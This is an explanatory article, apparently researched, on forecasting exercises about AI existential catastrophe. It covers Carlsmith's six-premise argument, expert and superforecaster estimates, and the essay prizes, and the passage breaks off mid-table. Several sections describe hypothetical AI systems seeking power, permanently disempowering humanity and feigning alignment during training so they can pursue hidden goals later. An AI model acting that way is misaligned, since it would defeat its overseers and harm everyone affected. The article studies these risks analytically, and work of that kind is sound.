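# Forecasting Contests on AI Catastrophe and the Six-Premise Argument

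## The six premises and the exercises that put AI catastrophe to forecasters

Forecasting contests on AI catastrophe are organised attempts to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Between 2021 and 2024, foundations, a research institute and teams of experienced forecasters ran at least eight of these, including invited reviews, essay prizes and a four-month tournament. Such a catastrophe has no precedent, so there is no base rate to start from, and thoughtful people who have studied the question give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or more.

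Much of this work goes back to Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), released a draft in April 2021. He broke the case for worry into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplied the probabilities. A forecaster who rejects his total can then say which premise's probability they dispute. The later exercises raise the question of whether this method has brought forecasters with proven records closer to specialists in AI risk, or has only shown where the two groups disagree.

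### The argument and its arithmetic

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems whose objectives differ from those their makers intended. Money, computing resources and influence over people help with almost any objective, so a capable system with an unintended one may have reason to seek power at human expense. He limits the argument to what he calls APS systems, short for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion, but not necessarily at everything. It makes and executes plans based on a model of the world that represents with reasonable accuracy what the system would gain by holding power over people.

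Each premise after the first gets a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Suppose snow falls on 20% of winter mornings, and a train runs late on 60% of snowy mornings and 10% of the others. The chance of both snow and a late train is 20% × 60%, or 12%. The train runs late on 20% of all mornings, and multiplying by that overall rate instead would wrongly give 20% × 20%, or 4%. To avoid this mistake, a forecaster working through Carlsmith's premises has to assume, for each of the five later premises, that the earlier ones are true, and then estimate the probability of the next. Critics who speak of a "multi-stage fallacy" doubt that people manage to do this.

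All six premises carry the deadline of 2070. The short names are those of the questionnaire that Open Philanthropy gave to reviewers.

| Premise | Claim, given the premises above it | Carlsmith's 2021 figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
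| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that would, yet look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
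| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In one line, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

The wording of some premises matters for how forecasters later interpreted them. Alignment Difficulty compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build dangerous ones that buyers would still want. If both are about equally hard, the premise is false, even if safe systems are hard to build. The damage threshold in High-Impact Failures is in 2021 dollars and equals about six Hurricane Katrinas. That is far short of losing control of the world, which is partly why Carlsmith gives the next premise, Disempowerment, 40%. It does not require a single AI in charge. Carlsmith compares it to the position of chimpanzees, who have lost any say over their future even though no one human rules them. The last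 premise is not certain because the systems that took over might conceivably build a future of great value, and whether they would is a question of ethics as well as forecasting.

Carlsmith wrote that his probabilities for the premises "should be held very lightly" and that he had not worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market. Their product ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high values, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, since AI could seize power without every premise holding (a laboratory might build an APS system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive), and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

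In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall probability above 10%, but he left the six figures in the text unchanged, so only his original 5% total has a breakdown. If a group of forecasters gave 1%, their estimate would be a fifth of his original total and less than a tenth of the revised one.

### Who made the forecasts

Superforecasters are chosen for their past accuracy. The original ones came from a geopolitical forecasting competition funded by the US intelligence community, according to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and cofounder of the company Good Judgment, led a team in the competition, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes them as the most successful two percent of that team's volunteers. About 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, so luck cannot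 explain most of their standing. The company now has a network of nearly 200 and recruits from its public site, Good Judgment Open, where top performers among more than 100,000 users can qualify on accuracy, quality and other factors. The competition's questions closed within months or a year or two, so a good record on them is weaker evidence of accuracy about an event in 2070, though how much weaker is disputed.

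Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of AI or existential risk, whatever their forecasting record. These experts vary in their familiarity with AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Open Philanthropy invited to review Carlsmith's report, described himself in his review as "less steeped in the AI debate". Some of the superforecasters who later assessed the report also had expertise in AI. Self-selection is another complication. Carlsmith conceded that the people he talks to most about the subject are "heavily selected for being concerned", and the same must be true to some degree of anyone who makes a career of studying AI risk.

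The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked superforecasters and experts the same questions. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director said it did so because policy debates tend to assume that such risks are large enough to matter, yet participants seldom state the number they start from. He allowed that both groups might be wrong, but said their estimates at least let readers say whether they are more or less worried than those groups.

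### The exercises

Open Philanthropy began by collecting reviews of Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith (2021), *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, posted the first batch in December of that year and added more later. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) is a completed copy of the reviewers' questionnaire, which asks about each premise with its conditions spelled out, as in "By 2070, and conditional on TIMELINES above". The questionnaire also explains that calling an event less than 10% likely means you would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on a chosen face than win $10,000 if the event happens. The reviewers had read Carlsmith's own figures before they gave theirs, and Aschenbrenner's answer on Incentives reads "Joe gives 80%; that seems right to me." Such agreement is weaker evidence than two people reaching the same number independently.

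Forecasters in a second exercise on the six premises also saw the report's numbers before making their predictions. Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and make their own predictions on its questions. It also commissioned forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely AGI was to cause humanity's extinction or permanently curtail its potential.

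Entrants for the essay prizes instead tried to change someone else's probabilities. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic body under the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for work that shifted its own estimates far enough, and arranged for a panel of superforecasters to check its judging. FTX's bankruptcy ended the competition before the closing date of 23 December. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a replacement contest with six prizes totaling $225,000, in which entrants tried to persuade a panel of the foundation's employees. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) called it the "spiritual successor" of the earlier prize and hoped that people who had begun essays for the Future Fund would still publish them.

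FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 forecasters, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants went through four stages of deliberation, and FRI rewarded them for accurate predictions and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In the same year, Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records in public competitions, published probabilities for a takeover by misaligned AI.

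FRI published two more studies on the subject in 2024. One was an adversarial collaboration, in which it brought together people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it to find out which questions lay behind their disagreement. For the other, on conditional trees, it interviewed experts to find informative questions about nearer events, then asked superforecasters how each answer would change their probability of extinction.

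| Date | Exercise and organiser | Participants | Outcome | Deadline | Form of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Reviews of Carlsmith's report, Open Philanthropy | About a dozen invited reviewers | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | All six premises |
| June–October 2022 | XPT, FRI | 169 superforecasters and experts | Death of more than 10% of humans within five years; extinction | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Outcome, no premises |
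| September 2022 | Samotsvety's forecasts | Members of the team | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2100 | Outcome, no premises |
| September–December 2022 | Essay prize, Future Fund | Essay writers; the fund's staff and superforecasters as judges | Extinction or drastic loss of potential through loss of control of AGI | AGI by 2070; none for the catastrophe | One conditional question |
| 2022–23 | Good Judgment's review for Open Philanthropy | 21 superforecasters | As in Carlsmith's report; also catastrophe from AGI out of control | 2070; for the AGI question, 2200 | All six premises; also one conditional question |
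| March–May 2023 | Essay contest, Open Philanthropy | Essay writers; employees as judges | Existential catastrophe through loss of control of AGI | AGI by 2070; none for the catastrophe | One conditional question |
| 2024 | Adversarial collaboration, FRI | People concerned about AI risk and sceptics | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | Outcome, then possible cruxes |
| 2024 | Conditional trees, FRI | Experts in interviews; eight superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Outcome, then the same outcome given nearer events |

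Only the invited reviews and Good Judgment's project had people assess all six premises, so only they test the decomposition. The conditions in FRI's 2024 studies are events that might serve as evidence about the risk, such as an alarming or reassuring result in the next few years. They are not steps in a chain leading to catastrophe, and nobody multiplies their probabilities to reach a total.

A question of the form "if AGI arrives by 2070, how likely is catastrophe?" falls in between. It leaves out the dispute over timelines and combines the premises from Incentives to Catastrophe into one judgement. Dropping the first premise from Carlsmith's figures gives a roughly comparable estimate of 7.9% (0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). The match with the essay prizes is still inexact, because Carlsmith counts only catastrophes before 2070, while the prize questions set 2070 as the latest date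 for AGI and count a catastrophe at any time after AGI arrives.

AGI also differs from an APS system. The Future Fund asked entrants to imagine a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, and it counted as AGI any systems that transformed the world to a comparable degree. Open Philanthropy meant AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost. A system that excelled at hacking and strategy but little else could meet the APS definition without meeting either definition of AGI, so a forecaster can consistently give APS systems by 2070 a higher probability than AGI by 2070.

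### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Extinction is the narrowest outcome in the table. The XPT counted any fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. Existential catastrophe is broader. Carlsmith, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines it as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation, and billions of people could survive one. He notes that an AI system might gain power mainly by peaceful means, for instance by selling useful goods and services, and humans could then lose control permanently without anyone dying.

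The XPT defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is more than 800 million people at a population of eight billion. This definition overlaps only partly with Carlsmith's existential catastrophe. An AI-assisted war that killed a billion people would meet the XPT's definition but not Carlsmith's if the survivors rebuilt. A permanent loss of control that killed no one would meet only Carlsmith's.

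A consistent forecaster must therefore give extinction by a certain date no higher a probability than existential catastrophe by that date, but may rank the 10% outcome as more or less likely than existential catastrophe. The estimates also cover different causes. Carlsmith's excludes cases where AI hands power to the wrong people and AI catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking. Comparing his 5% by 2070 with an XPT figure for 2100 would mix differences of opinion with differences in outcome, deadline and cause. It is safer to compare two groups that answered the same question in the same exercise.

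### When a gap has narrowed, and when it has been exposed

Here, a gap between two groups counts as *narrowed* if the ratio between their median overall probabilities shrinks, the median being the middle answer in a group. Suppose the specialists' median is 10% and the superforecasters' is 1%, and after months of argument the medians are 5% and 0.5%. The difference has halved, from 9 percentage points to 4.5, but the specialists still think catastrophe is ten times as likely, so the gap has not narrowed. If the medians had instead moved to 8% and 2%, the ratio would have fallen from ten to four. Ratios suit small probabilities, where a difference in percentage points can look trivial even when the groups disagree deeply. But when both probabilities are very small, a ratio can make an unimportant difference look large. For example, 0.1% and 0.01% are also ten times apart, and a government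 might reasonably treat them alike.

A gap between two forecasts has been *exposed* if it can be assigned to particular premises. Because each total is the product of six probabilities, the ratio between two people's totals is the product of their ratios on the six premises. Suppose a forecaster accepts all of Carlsmith's figures except the 40% for Disempowerment, which he lowers to 4%. His total is 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's, and one premise accounts for the entire gap. Another forecaster might also reach 0.5% by being somewhat more sceptical of every premise, with 44%, 54%, 27%, 44%, 27% and 65%. If both had answered only a single question about the outcome, their answers would be identical, but an argument about whether humans could contain a trillion-dollar AI failure might change the first forecaster's mind entirely and barely affect the second's.

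Forecasters may learn that nearly all their disagreement is about one premise and still disagree about it as much as before. The gap between their overall estimates can also close for poor reasons, because two people can reach the same total while disagreeing about every premise. If one person gives two premises probabilities of 80% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 80%, both multiply to 8%.

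## The case for asking premise by premise, and the essay prizes that followed from it

When Carlsmith revised his total to more than 10%, readers could not tell from that number alone whether he now expected capable systems sooner or thought them harder to control. A commenter on the Future Fund's prize announcement tried to work it out by dividing 10% by his old 65% for Timelines, which gives a probability of catastrophe above 15% once the systems are possible. If Carlsmith had also raised Timelines, to 85% for example, the same total would imply only a probability above 12%.

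In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought them better than phrases such as "significant risk" for conveying his best guesses and for "facilitating productive disagreement". A number for each premise serves that purpose better than a single total, because a critic then has to choose which premise to dispute. He wrote that the six premises divide up his main uncertainties in a way that feels roughly right to him, and that he would worry a lot less about the next half-century if he learned that any of them were false. A critic who refutes one premise therefore need not argue about the other five.

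The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. For Timelines, Carlsmith relied on forecasts of AI progress and invited readers to substitute their own. Incentives depends on whether useful work requires systems that plan and understand their strategic position, and his 20% against it comes mainly from the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems can do the same jobs. His 40% for Alignment Difficulty depends on how machine learning works. Developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour without directly controlling the objectives those systems end up with, but strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. For High-Impact Failures, he weighed the warnings from smaller accidents and firms' strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes against his pessimism about international coordination, for which he cites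 climate change. A machine-learning researcher and a scholar of arms control could each correct the premise they know about and leave the rest alone, whereas giving a single number would require each to guess at the other's subject.

Readers can also change one estimate to see how much a dispute over that premise matters. A reader who thinks APS systems are almost certain by 2070 can raise Timelines from 65% to 95%. With the other estimates unchanged, this increases Carlsmith's total by less than half, from 5.1% to 7.5%. Halving Disempowerment to 20% instead lowers the total to 2.6%.

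Carlsmith accepted that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so longer arguments tend to get lower totals. But he pointed out that a forecaster who answers in one step can overlook how many things have to happen together. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65% for APS systems becoming feasible, 35% for alignment being much harder than building something dangerous and attractive, and 20% for the resulting systems disempowering humanity catastrophically. The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%, the same as for the six-premise version. He thought this a weak check because he was by then used to thinking in six steps. The shorter version drops the requirements of strong incentives and a trillion dollars of damage, so it covers every scenario in the longer one and some others, and its total should have been at least as high.

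Carlsmith also conceded that people who disagree about a premise may not have the same thing in mind, whereas the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070 is less ambiguous. A critic who rejects Alignment Difficulty, for example, may be reading "much harder" differently from Carlsmith.

### The Future Fund's offer

In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead and colleagues (2022) explained that they were offering the prize because they expected to allocate hundreds of millions of dollars or more based on difficult judgement calls that they thought others had scrutinised too little. They wanted to find out quickly whether AI risk was "a misguided sideshow" or deserved even more of their attention. They posed three propositions and gave Beckstead's probability for each, which he described as the betting odds he would consider fair.

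| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or drastic loss of potential through loss of control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% (no upper threshold) | no such prize |

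An entrant could also win a smaller prize of $200,000, without moving Beckstead past a threshold, by writing the new standard reference on any of the questions or the standard critique of his position. At least six entries would share the lowest tiers, of $50,000 and $15,000.

Although the first proposition is a single conditional question, Beckstead explained his answer through Carlsmith's premises. He called Carlsmith's estimates pretty reasonable, though he thought the final figure was perhaps somewhat low, and said he would probably update if someone convinced him that the premises' probabilities should be much higher or lower. Carlsmith's acknowledgements thank Beckstead for guidance and support throughout the investigation, so he was not a detached reader. Premise-by-premise criticism had not moved him far by then. Open Philanthropy's invited reviewers had already given their own figures,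 and Beckstead wrote that their reviews were helpful to varying degrees but would not have won large prizes.

Beckstead and Carlsmith reached similar totals from different estimates. Beckstead described his probability distribution for the date of AGI as roughly a trapezoid over the century, about twice as high at the start as at the end. A distribution of that shape that gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2100 reaches 20% in 2043, as he stated, and a little over 40% in 2070. Multiplying that by his 15% for catastrophe after AGI arrives gives about 6%, close to Carlsmith's original 5%. Carlsmith's estimates were 65% for the arrival of the technology and 7.9% for catastrophe after it. Some of the difference comes from differing definitions and deadlines, but if the two men had published only their totals, they would have seemed to agree.

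Beckstead gave no probabilities of his own for the premises, and would-be entrants wanted them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, had begun an essay arguing for a higher risk but got stuck because, he told Beckstead, "I don't know what your cruxes are". Habryka reasoned that they had probably read most of the same arguments, so the difference must come from some belief that Beckstead held and he did not. Beckstead replied by quoting his remarks on Carlsmith's premises. He added that it would help if entrants explained how Carlsmith's probabilities should change, or offered another set of propositions with probabilities that led to a conclusion. This exchange is about as good a practical argument for decomposition as the prize produced, since Beckstead could point to the premises when a critic asked which beliefs to challenge. But without his own numbers for them, nobody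 could tell which premises made his 15% nearly twice Carlsmith's 7.9%.

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, said he would be more likely to enter if he knew where the cruxes were and why earlier criticism had failed. Open Philanthropy had already paid for outside reviews of its reports on AI timelines and economic growth. In his reading, several reviewers disagreed strongly, but the people relying on the reports had not changed their views. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, answered that he had published a response to each review, and that the reviewers of one had mostly questioned its precision without saying whether the estimate was too high or too low.

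### Why it was easier to argue the risk down

Because the premises are multiplied together, the Future Fund's prizes for lowering Beckstead's estimate were much easier to reach than those for raising it. Suppose he shared Carlsmith's figures except for Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, and put both of those at 55% instead of 40%. His estimate would be almost exactly 15%. An entrant could then bring it down to 7% by persuading him to lower Disempowerment alone to 26%. No single premise could raise it to 35%, because even certainty about Disempowerment would only bring it to 27%. The entrant would have to raise both Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment to about 84%. The difference is greater at the $1.5 million level. Lowering Disempowerment to just under 11% would bring the estimate below 3%, but certainty about both premises would raise it only to 49%, and it would have to pass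 75%.

When several probabilities are multiplied, one very low value can bring the product close to zero, but raising one value to 100% still leaves the product limited by the others. An essay about a single premise can therefore more easily lower than raise the estimate of someone who reasons through premises, unless it adds a route to catastrophe that bypasses them. This asymmetry doesn't apply to someone who holds an estimate of 15% without breaking it into steps.

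### Large shifts, and questions about solutions

Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting team, objected that the thresholds would distort what people wrote. If one essay moved Beckstead from 15% to 11% and another moved him from 11% to 7%, either only the second author would win or neither would. Two good essays that pushed in opposite directions would cancel out and earn nothing. An entrant with evidence on both sides had a financial reason to present only one side. Sempere proposed paying in proportion to the size of each shift.

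Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, thought large shifts were worth disproportionately more than small ones. Suppose a funder considers two scenarios equally likely and splits the money evenly between them. An essay that moves the odds by one percentage point leads the funder to move 1% of the money, and each dollar moved does only about 1% more good. A ten-point change moves ten times as much money, and each of those dollars does about ten times as much extra good, so the essay is worth roughly a hundred times as much. Beckstead and colleagues had given a simpler version of the same defence, saying that large changes would have clearer consequences for their grants and would be easier to recognise. Sempere accepted that large shifts might be much more valuable, but held that paying for information leaves less room for such distortions than paying for changed minds.

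Both points seem right, and together they count against setting a threshold on the total probability. Careful work on one premise usually changes the total only modestly. An essay that persuaded Beckstead to cut High-Impact Failures from 65% to 50% would have lowered his total from 15% to about 11.5% and won none of the headline awards, though it might have settled most of his uncertainty about that premise. The fund could have given such an essay a discretionary award, but this was not guaranteed.

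Another commenter wanted prizes for essays that made the fund surer of its existing view, since a firmer belief can also change decisions, for example by justifying larger grants now. Beckstead said this would have complicated the competition, and he thought that seeing the best arguments for quite different views was the main way to make his own more robust.

A wider complaint was that the prizes rewarded only forecasts. Michael Dickens noted that Beckstead and colleagues had said they might be focusing on the wrong aspects of the problem, yet an entrant who proved this could not win any of the prizes. He also thought that persuading a funder that the alignment problem costs ten times more to solve would be much easier than persuading them that the risk is ten times lower, although both conclusions make the work equally less cost-effective. A commenter who worked in the field added that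 even a 7% risk would need solutions, and that people with experience of governance and non-proliferation talks might have ideas that the contest gave them no reason to write down. Others pointed out that the organisers had named two dangers, loss of control to AI systems and concentration of power among the systems' owners, but had asked only about the first.

Beckstead replied to Dickens that the prize was an experiment, that more might follow, and that he had wanted to start with something the fund could communicate and judge relatively cleanly. That is a fair reason for a first attempt, but it left out one of the main benefits that supporters see in decomposition. A funder who learns that most of the risk comes from, for example, weak responses to early accidents knows where to spend money as well as how much to worry, and the prize had no category for that kind of finding. Entrants could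 have brought in solutions indirectly, as one commenter observed, because a cheap, working method of alignment would itself lower the probability of catastrophe.

The Future Fund never announced a winner. After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote in a personal capacity that payment seemed very unlikely. Some of the essays were still published. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists work by Katja Grace, who set out counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk, and by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that AI will change the world without taking it over. In the comments on *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022), one entrant with a part-time AI safety grant said that the essay had taken no time away from that work and would almost certainly not exist without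 the prize or some other payment.

### Open Philanthropy's replacement

Open Philanthropy adopted the idea but dropped the thresholds. It kept two of the three propositions as questions, asking for the probability of AGI by 2043 and the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrives by 2070. An essay could win by changing a judge's central estimate or the spread of probabilities around it. An essay that changed nobody's estimate could still earn credit by clarifying a concept or identifying a crux. Considerations that changed a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the score and conceptual clarity for 33%. This answered most of Sempere's complaint, since small shifts now counted and the six prizes went to the best entries whatever the size of their effect.

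Open Philanthropy also dropped the outside jury. According to its *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, the judges were foundation employees and contractors who knew the issues around advanced AI. The organisers kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not tailor their essays to one judge's opinions.

David Thorstad, a philosopher and frequent critic of arguments about existential risk, had already asked the Future Fund for judges less worried about AI, and he now asked Open Philanthropy for a broader panel. He said that a foundation offering a prize to advance understanding of a topic would ordinarily put one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the rest with leading scientists, academics and professionals. He cited research suggesting that self-selecting, like-minded groups are prone to groupthink and polarisation, and he expected such contests mainly to confirm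 what the group already believed.

Jason Schukraft, replying for the organisers in the comments on the announcement he wrote with Favaloro, shared the concern about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people who shared Open Philanthropy's outlook, and he worried that judges would miss an excellent point written in an unfamiliar style. The organisers had considered outside judges but decided against them because the aim was to update the foundation's thinking, and outsiders would find it harder to represent its point of view. Other commenters agreed that nobody was better placed than Open Philanthropy to say what had changed its mind. Thorstad replied that an argument can be compelling even if Open Philanthropy doesn't find it so.

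The two sides partly had different uses of the contest in mind. In-house judges are the right choice if the aim is to record what persuades a particular funder. But outsiders learn much less from such a contest about whether the sceptics are correct, because an essay might lose either because it is wrong or because the judges could not see what it got right. The Future Fund's jury of superforecasters would have provided some evidence of which had happened, but FTX collapsed before the jury met, so nobody knows whether the superforecasters would have picked the same essays as the fund's staff.

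Schukraft and Favaloro published the range of opinion among several judges, which the Future Fund could not do. The panellists' estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two figures at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for moving Beckstead. Their estimates for catastrophe given AGI by 2070 ranged from about 5% to about 50%, wider than the Future Fund's corresponding figures of 7% and 35%. The highest and lowest estimates on the panel were therefore further apart than a shift for which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. The tenfold spread in the catastrophe estimates is also as large as many of the gaps between superforecasters and specialists.

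### The six winners

Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions. The contest awarded two first prizes of $50,000 each, two second prizes of $37,500 each and two third prizes of $25,000 each.

Three of the six winning essays challenged Alignment Difficulty. Quintin Pope shared first place with *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a pessimistic prediction that an AI's abilities will leap ahead in many fields at once while its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who predict this often cite human evolution, which produced minds that came to pursue goals other than reproduction. Pope argued that human abilities leapt ahead when culture let people build on what earlier generations had learned, which evolution could not pass on, whereas AI training already puts accumulated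 knowledge directly into the system. If he is right, pessimists lose one argument for expecting safety methods to fail suddenly, but they may have others.

David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment Is <1% Likely by Default*, which won a second prize, concerns systems that behave well in training only so that they can pursue other goals once in use. Wheaton argued that a system would do this only if it developed long-range goals and an understanding of its own situation before it grasped what its trainers wanted, and that the usual order of training makes this unlikely. Carlsmith had already called deception "a fairly specific behavior", limited to systems with particular incentives. He also gave other reasons a dangerous system could look attractive, such as very profitable abilities, overconfidence about controlling it, and competition between developers. A reader who accepted Wheaton's figure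 would therefore lower Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment Difficulty, but would have no reason to bring it close to 1%.

Michael Cohen won a third prize for *Imitation Learning Is Probably Existentially Safe*. He defended systems that learn to act as humans would, arguing that a good imitation of a person would not try to seize the world. In Carlsmith's terms, this would make a safe system easier to build. Whether it makes the premise false depends on whether imitators are useful enough that developers don't go on to build other kinds of system.

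The other first prize went to an essay on Timelines. In *AGI and the EMH*, Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow relied on the efficient-market hypothesis (the EMH of the title), which holds that prices reflect what investors know. People who expect either enormous wealth or extinction have less reason to save, so if investors foresaw AGI, long-term interest rates after inflation would be high. Those rates were low, so the three concluded that investors did not expect AGI within 30 years. The argument depends on investors' foresight about a question most of them may never have considered. It also does not cover the last part of Carlsmith's period, since 30 years from early 2023 ends in 2053 and his premise runs to 2070.

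The remaining two winners did not single out a premise. Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* set a starting probability using reference classes, which are groups of past events that resemble an AI takeover in some respect. This is the main alternative to decomposition, because a forecaster who works from base rates can reach a total without an opinion on any step. Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* used a chain of premises but gave each one a range instead of a single figure. The 129 entries that did not win included Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 Is <1% Likely*, which took multiplication further than Carlsmith had.

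All six winners leaned toward lower risk or later AGI, though Pope only rebutted an argument for high risk and gave no low estimate of his own. Open Philanthropy's organiser said this was unsurprising because the foundation had asked for the best challenges to its worldview. This explains only part of the pattern, since the scoring rules treated both directions alike, and a persuasive case for 90% would have challenged a panellist at 5% as much as any sceptical essay challenged the one at 50%. Multiplying premises tends to lower estimates, which may account for some of the rest. The sceptical arguments may also have seemed newer, because the panel had presumably met most of the pessimists' arguments already. The direction of the six prizes is weak evidence about the risk itself. Schukraft wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, that they had sometimes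 liked a crisp defence of a conclusion they rejected, and that another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners.

### Whether the funder moved

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any change in its probabilities as a result of the contest. The announcement of the winners gave no new range to replace the 5% to 50% of March 2023. When readers asked how far the foundation had updated, the organiser replied that the foundation has no single view and that he would not interpret the winning entries as having collectively moved the judges' views very much. One reader who thought the risk urgent was upset by the list of winners because they took it to mean that Open Philanthropy was becoming less concerned. The organiser's reply suggests that this reading was mistaken.

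The six essays pointed the same way, so their effects cannot have cancelled out, and each probably had a small effect on the judges as a group. The rules allowed for this, since they ranked entries against one another and guaranteed six prizes even if nobody's estimate changed. The essays may also have changed some judges' views of a premise without much effect on their overall estimates. An essay against deceptive alignment could do this to a judge who worries mostly about careless deployment. The organisers had asked panellists only for overall estimates, so the responses would not show such a change.

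Schukraft announced a further award of $75,000 to FRI for its report on the XPT, in which superforecasters had given much lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than specialists. He called its results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had paid nothing specifically for the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended two grants, together worth $6.3 million over three years, for FRI's later research. The praise is still striking because the foundation had received 135 essays, and its staff gave the highest praise to overall probabilities from people with good forecasting records, in a tournament that had not used Carlsmith's premises.

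## The case that multiplying premises understates the risk

Some of Carlsmith's critics think he put the risk far too low, and they blame both the numbers he multiplied and the multiplication itself. They accuse him of the multi-stage (or multiple-stage) fallacy, a name that comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. Yudkowsky described the fallacy in 2016, and his main example was not about AI.

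In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Silver wrote that to win the Republican nomination, Donald Trump would have to get through an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying the six gives 1 in 64, so he put Trump's chances at 2% at most. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to start, Trump had passed the first four stages by the following March, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance (50% × 50%) for a candidate who had got that far.

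Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and a low figure may have been reasonable in August 2015. Yudkowsky objects to the 25% chance for the last two stages. A candidate who survives the first four stages probably has more support than forecasters thought, but Silver seems to have judged the last two as if Trump's survival would teach him nothing. The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because by March market prices reflected how comfortably Trump had passed the earlier stages, whereas the 50% figures also had to cover cases where he barely survived. But a threefold gap is hard to explain by that alone.

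Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way, calling it "a doomed methodology". He was still making this criticism of Carlsmith years later, writing in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that the report had "enacted a blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy" to arrive at about 5%.

### Three errors under one name

The blogger Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's account at length in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). The account describes three errors, any of which can occur without the others: failing to condition each probability on the earlier steps, avoiding extreme probabilities, and leaving out other routes to the outcome.

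Forecasters who know that they should condition on earlier steps can still do it badly because, Yudkowsky argues, imagining a surprise changes our minds less than living through it would. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Open Philanthropy's invited reviewers, thought that much of the optimism about Carlsmith's premises depends on warning shots, which are AI failures bad enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from, and that there are many ways in which suitable ones might never come. Without them, researchers learn less about which training methods go wrong, companies have less reason to hold back, and governments are unprepared when a serious failure happens. The absence of warning shots would therefore make several premises more likely at once, which makes poor conditioning especially likely to matter in Carlsmith's argument.

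Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of useful warning shots and holds the following views about three of the premises.

| Premise | If warnings come | If they don't | Average |
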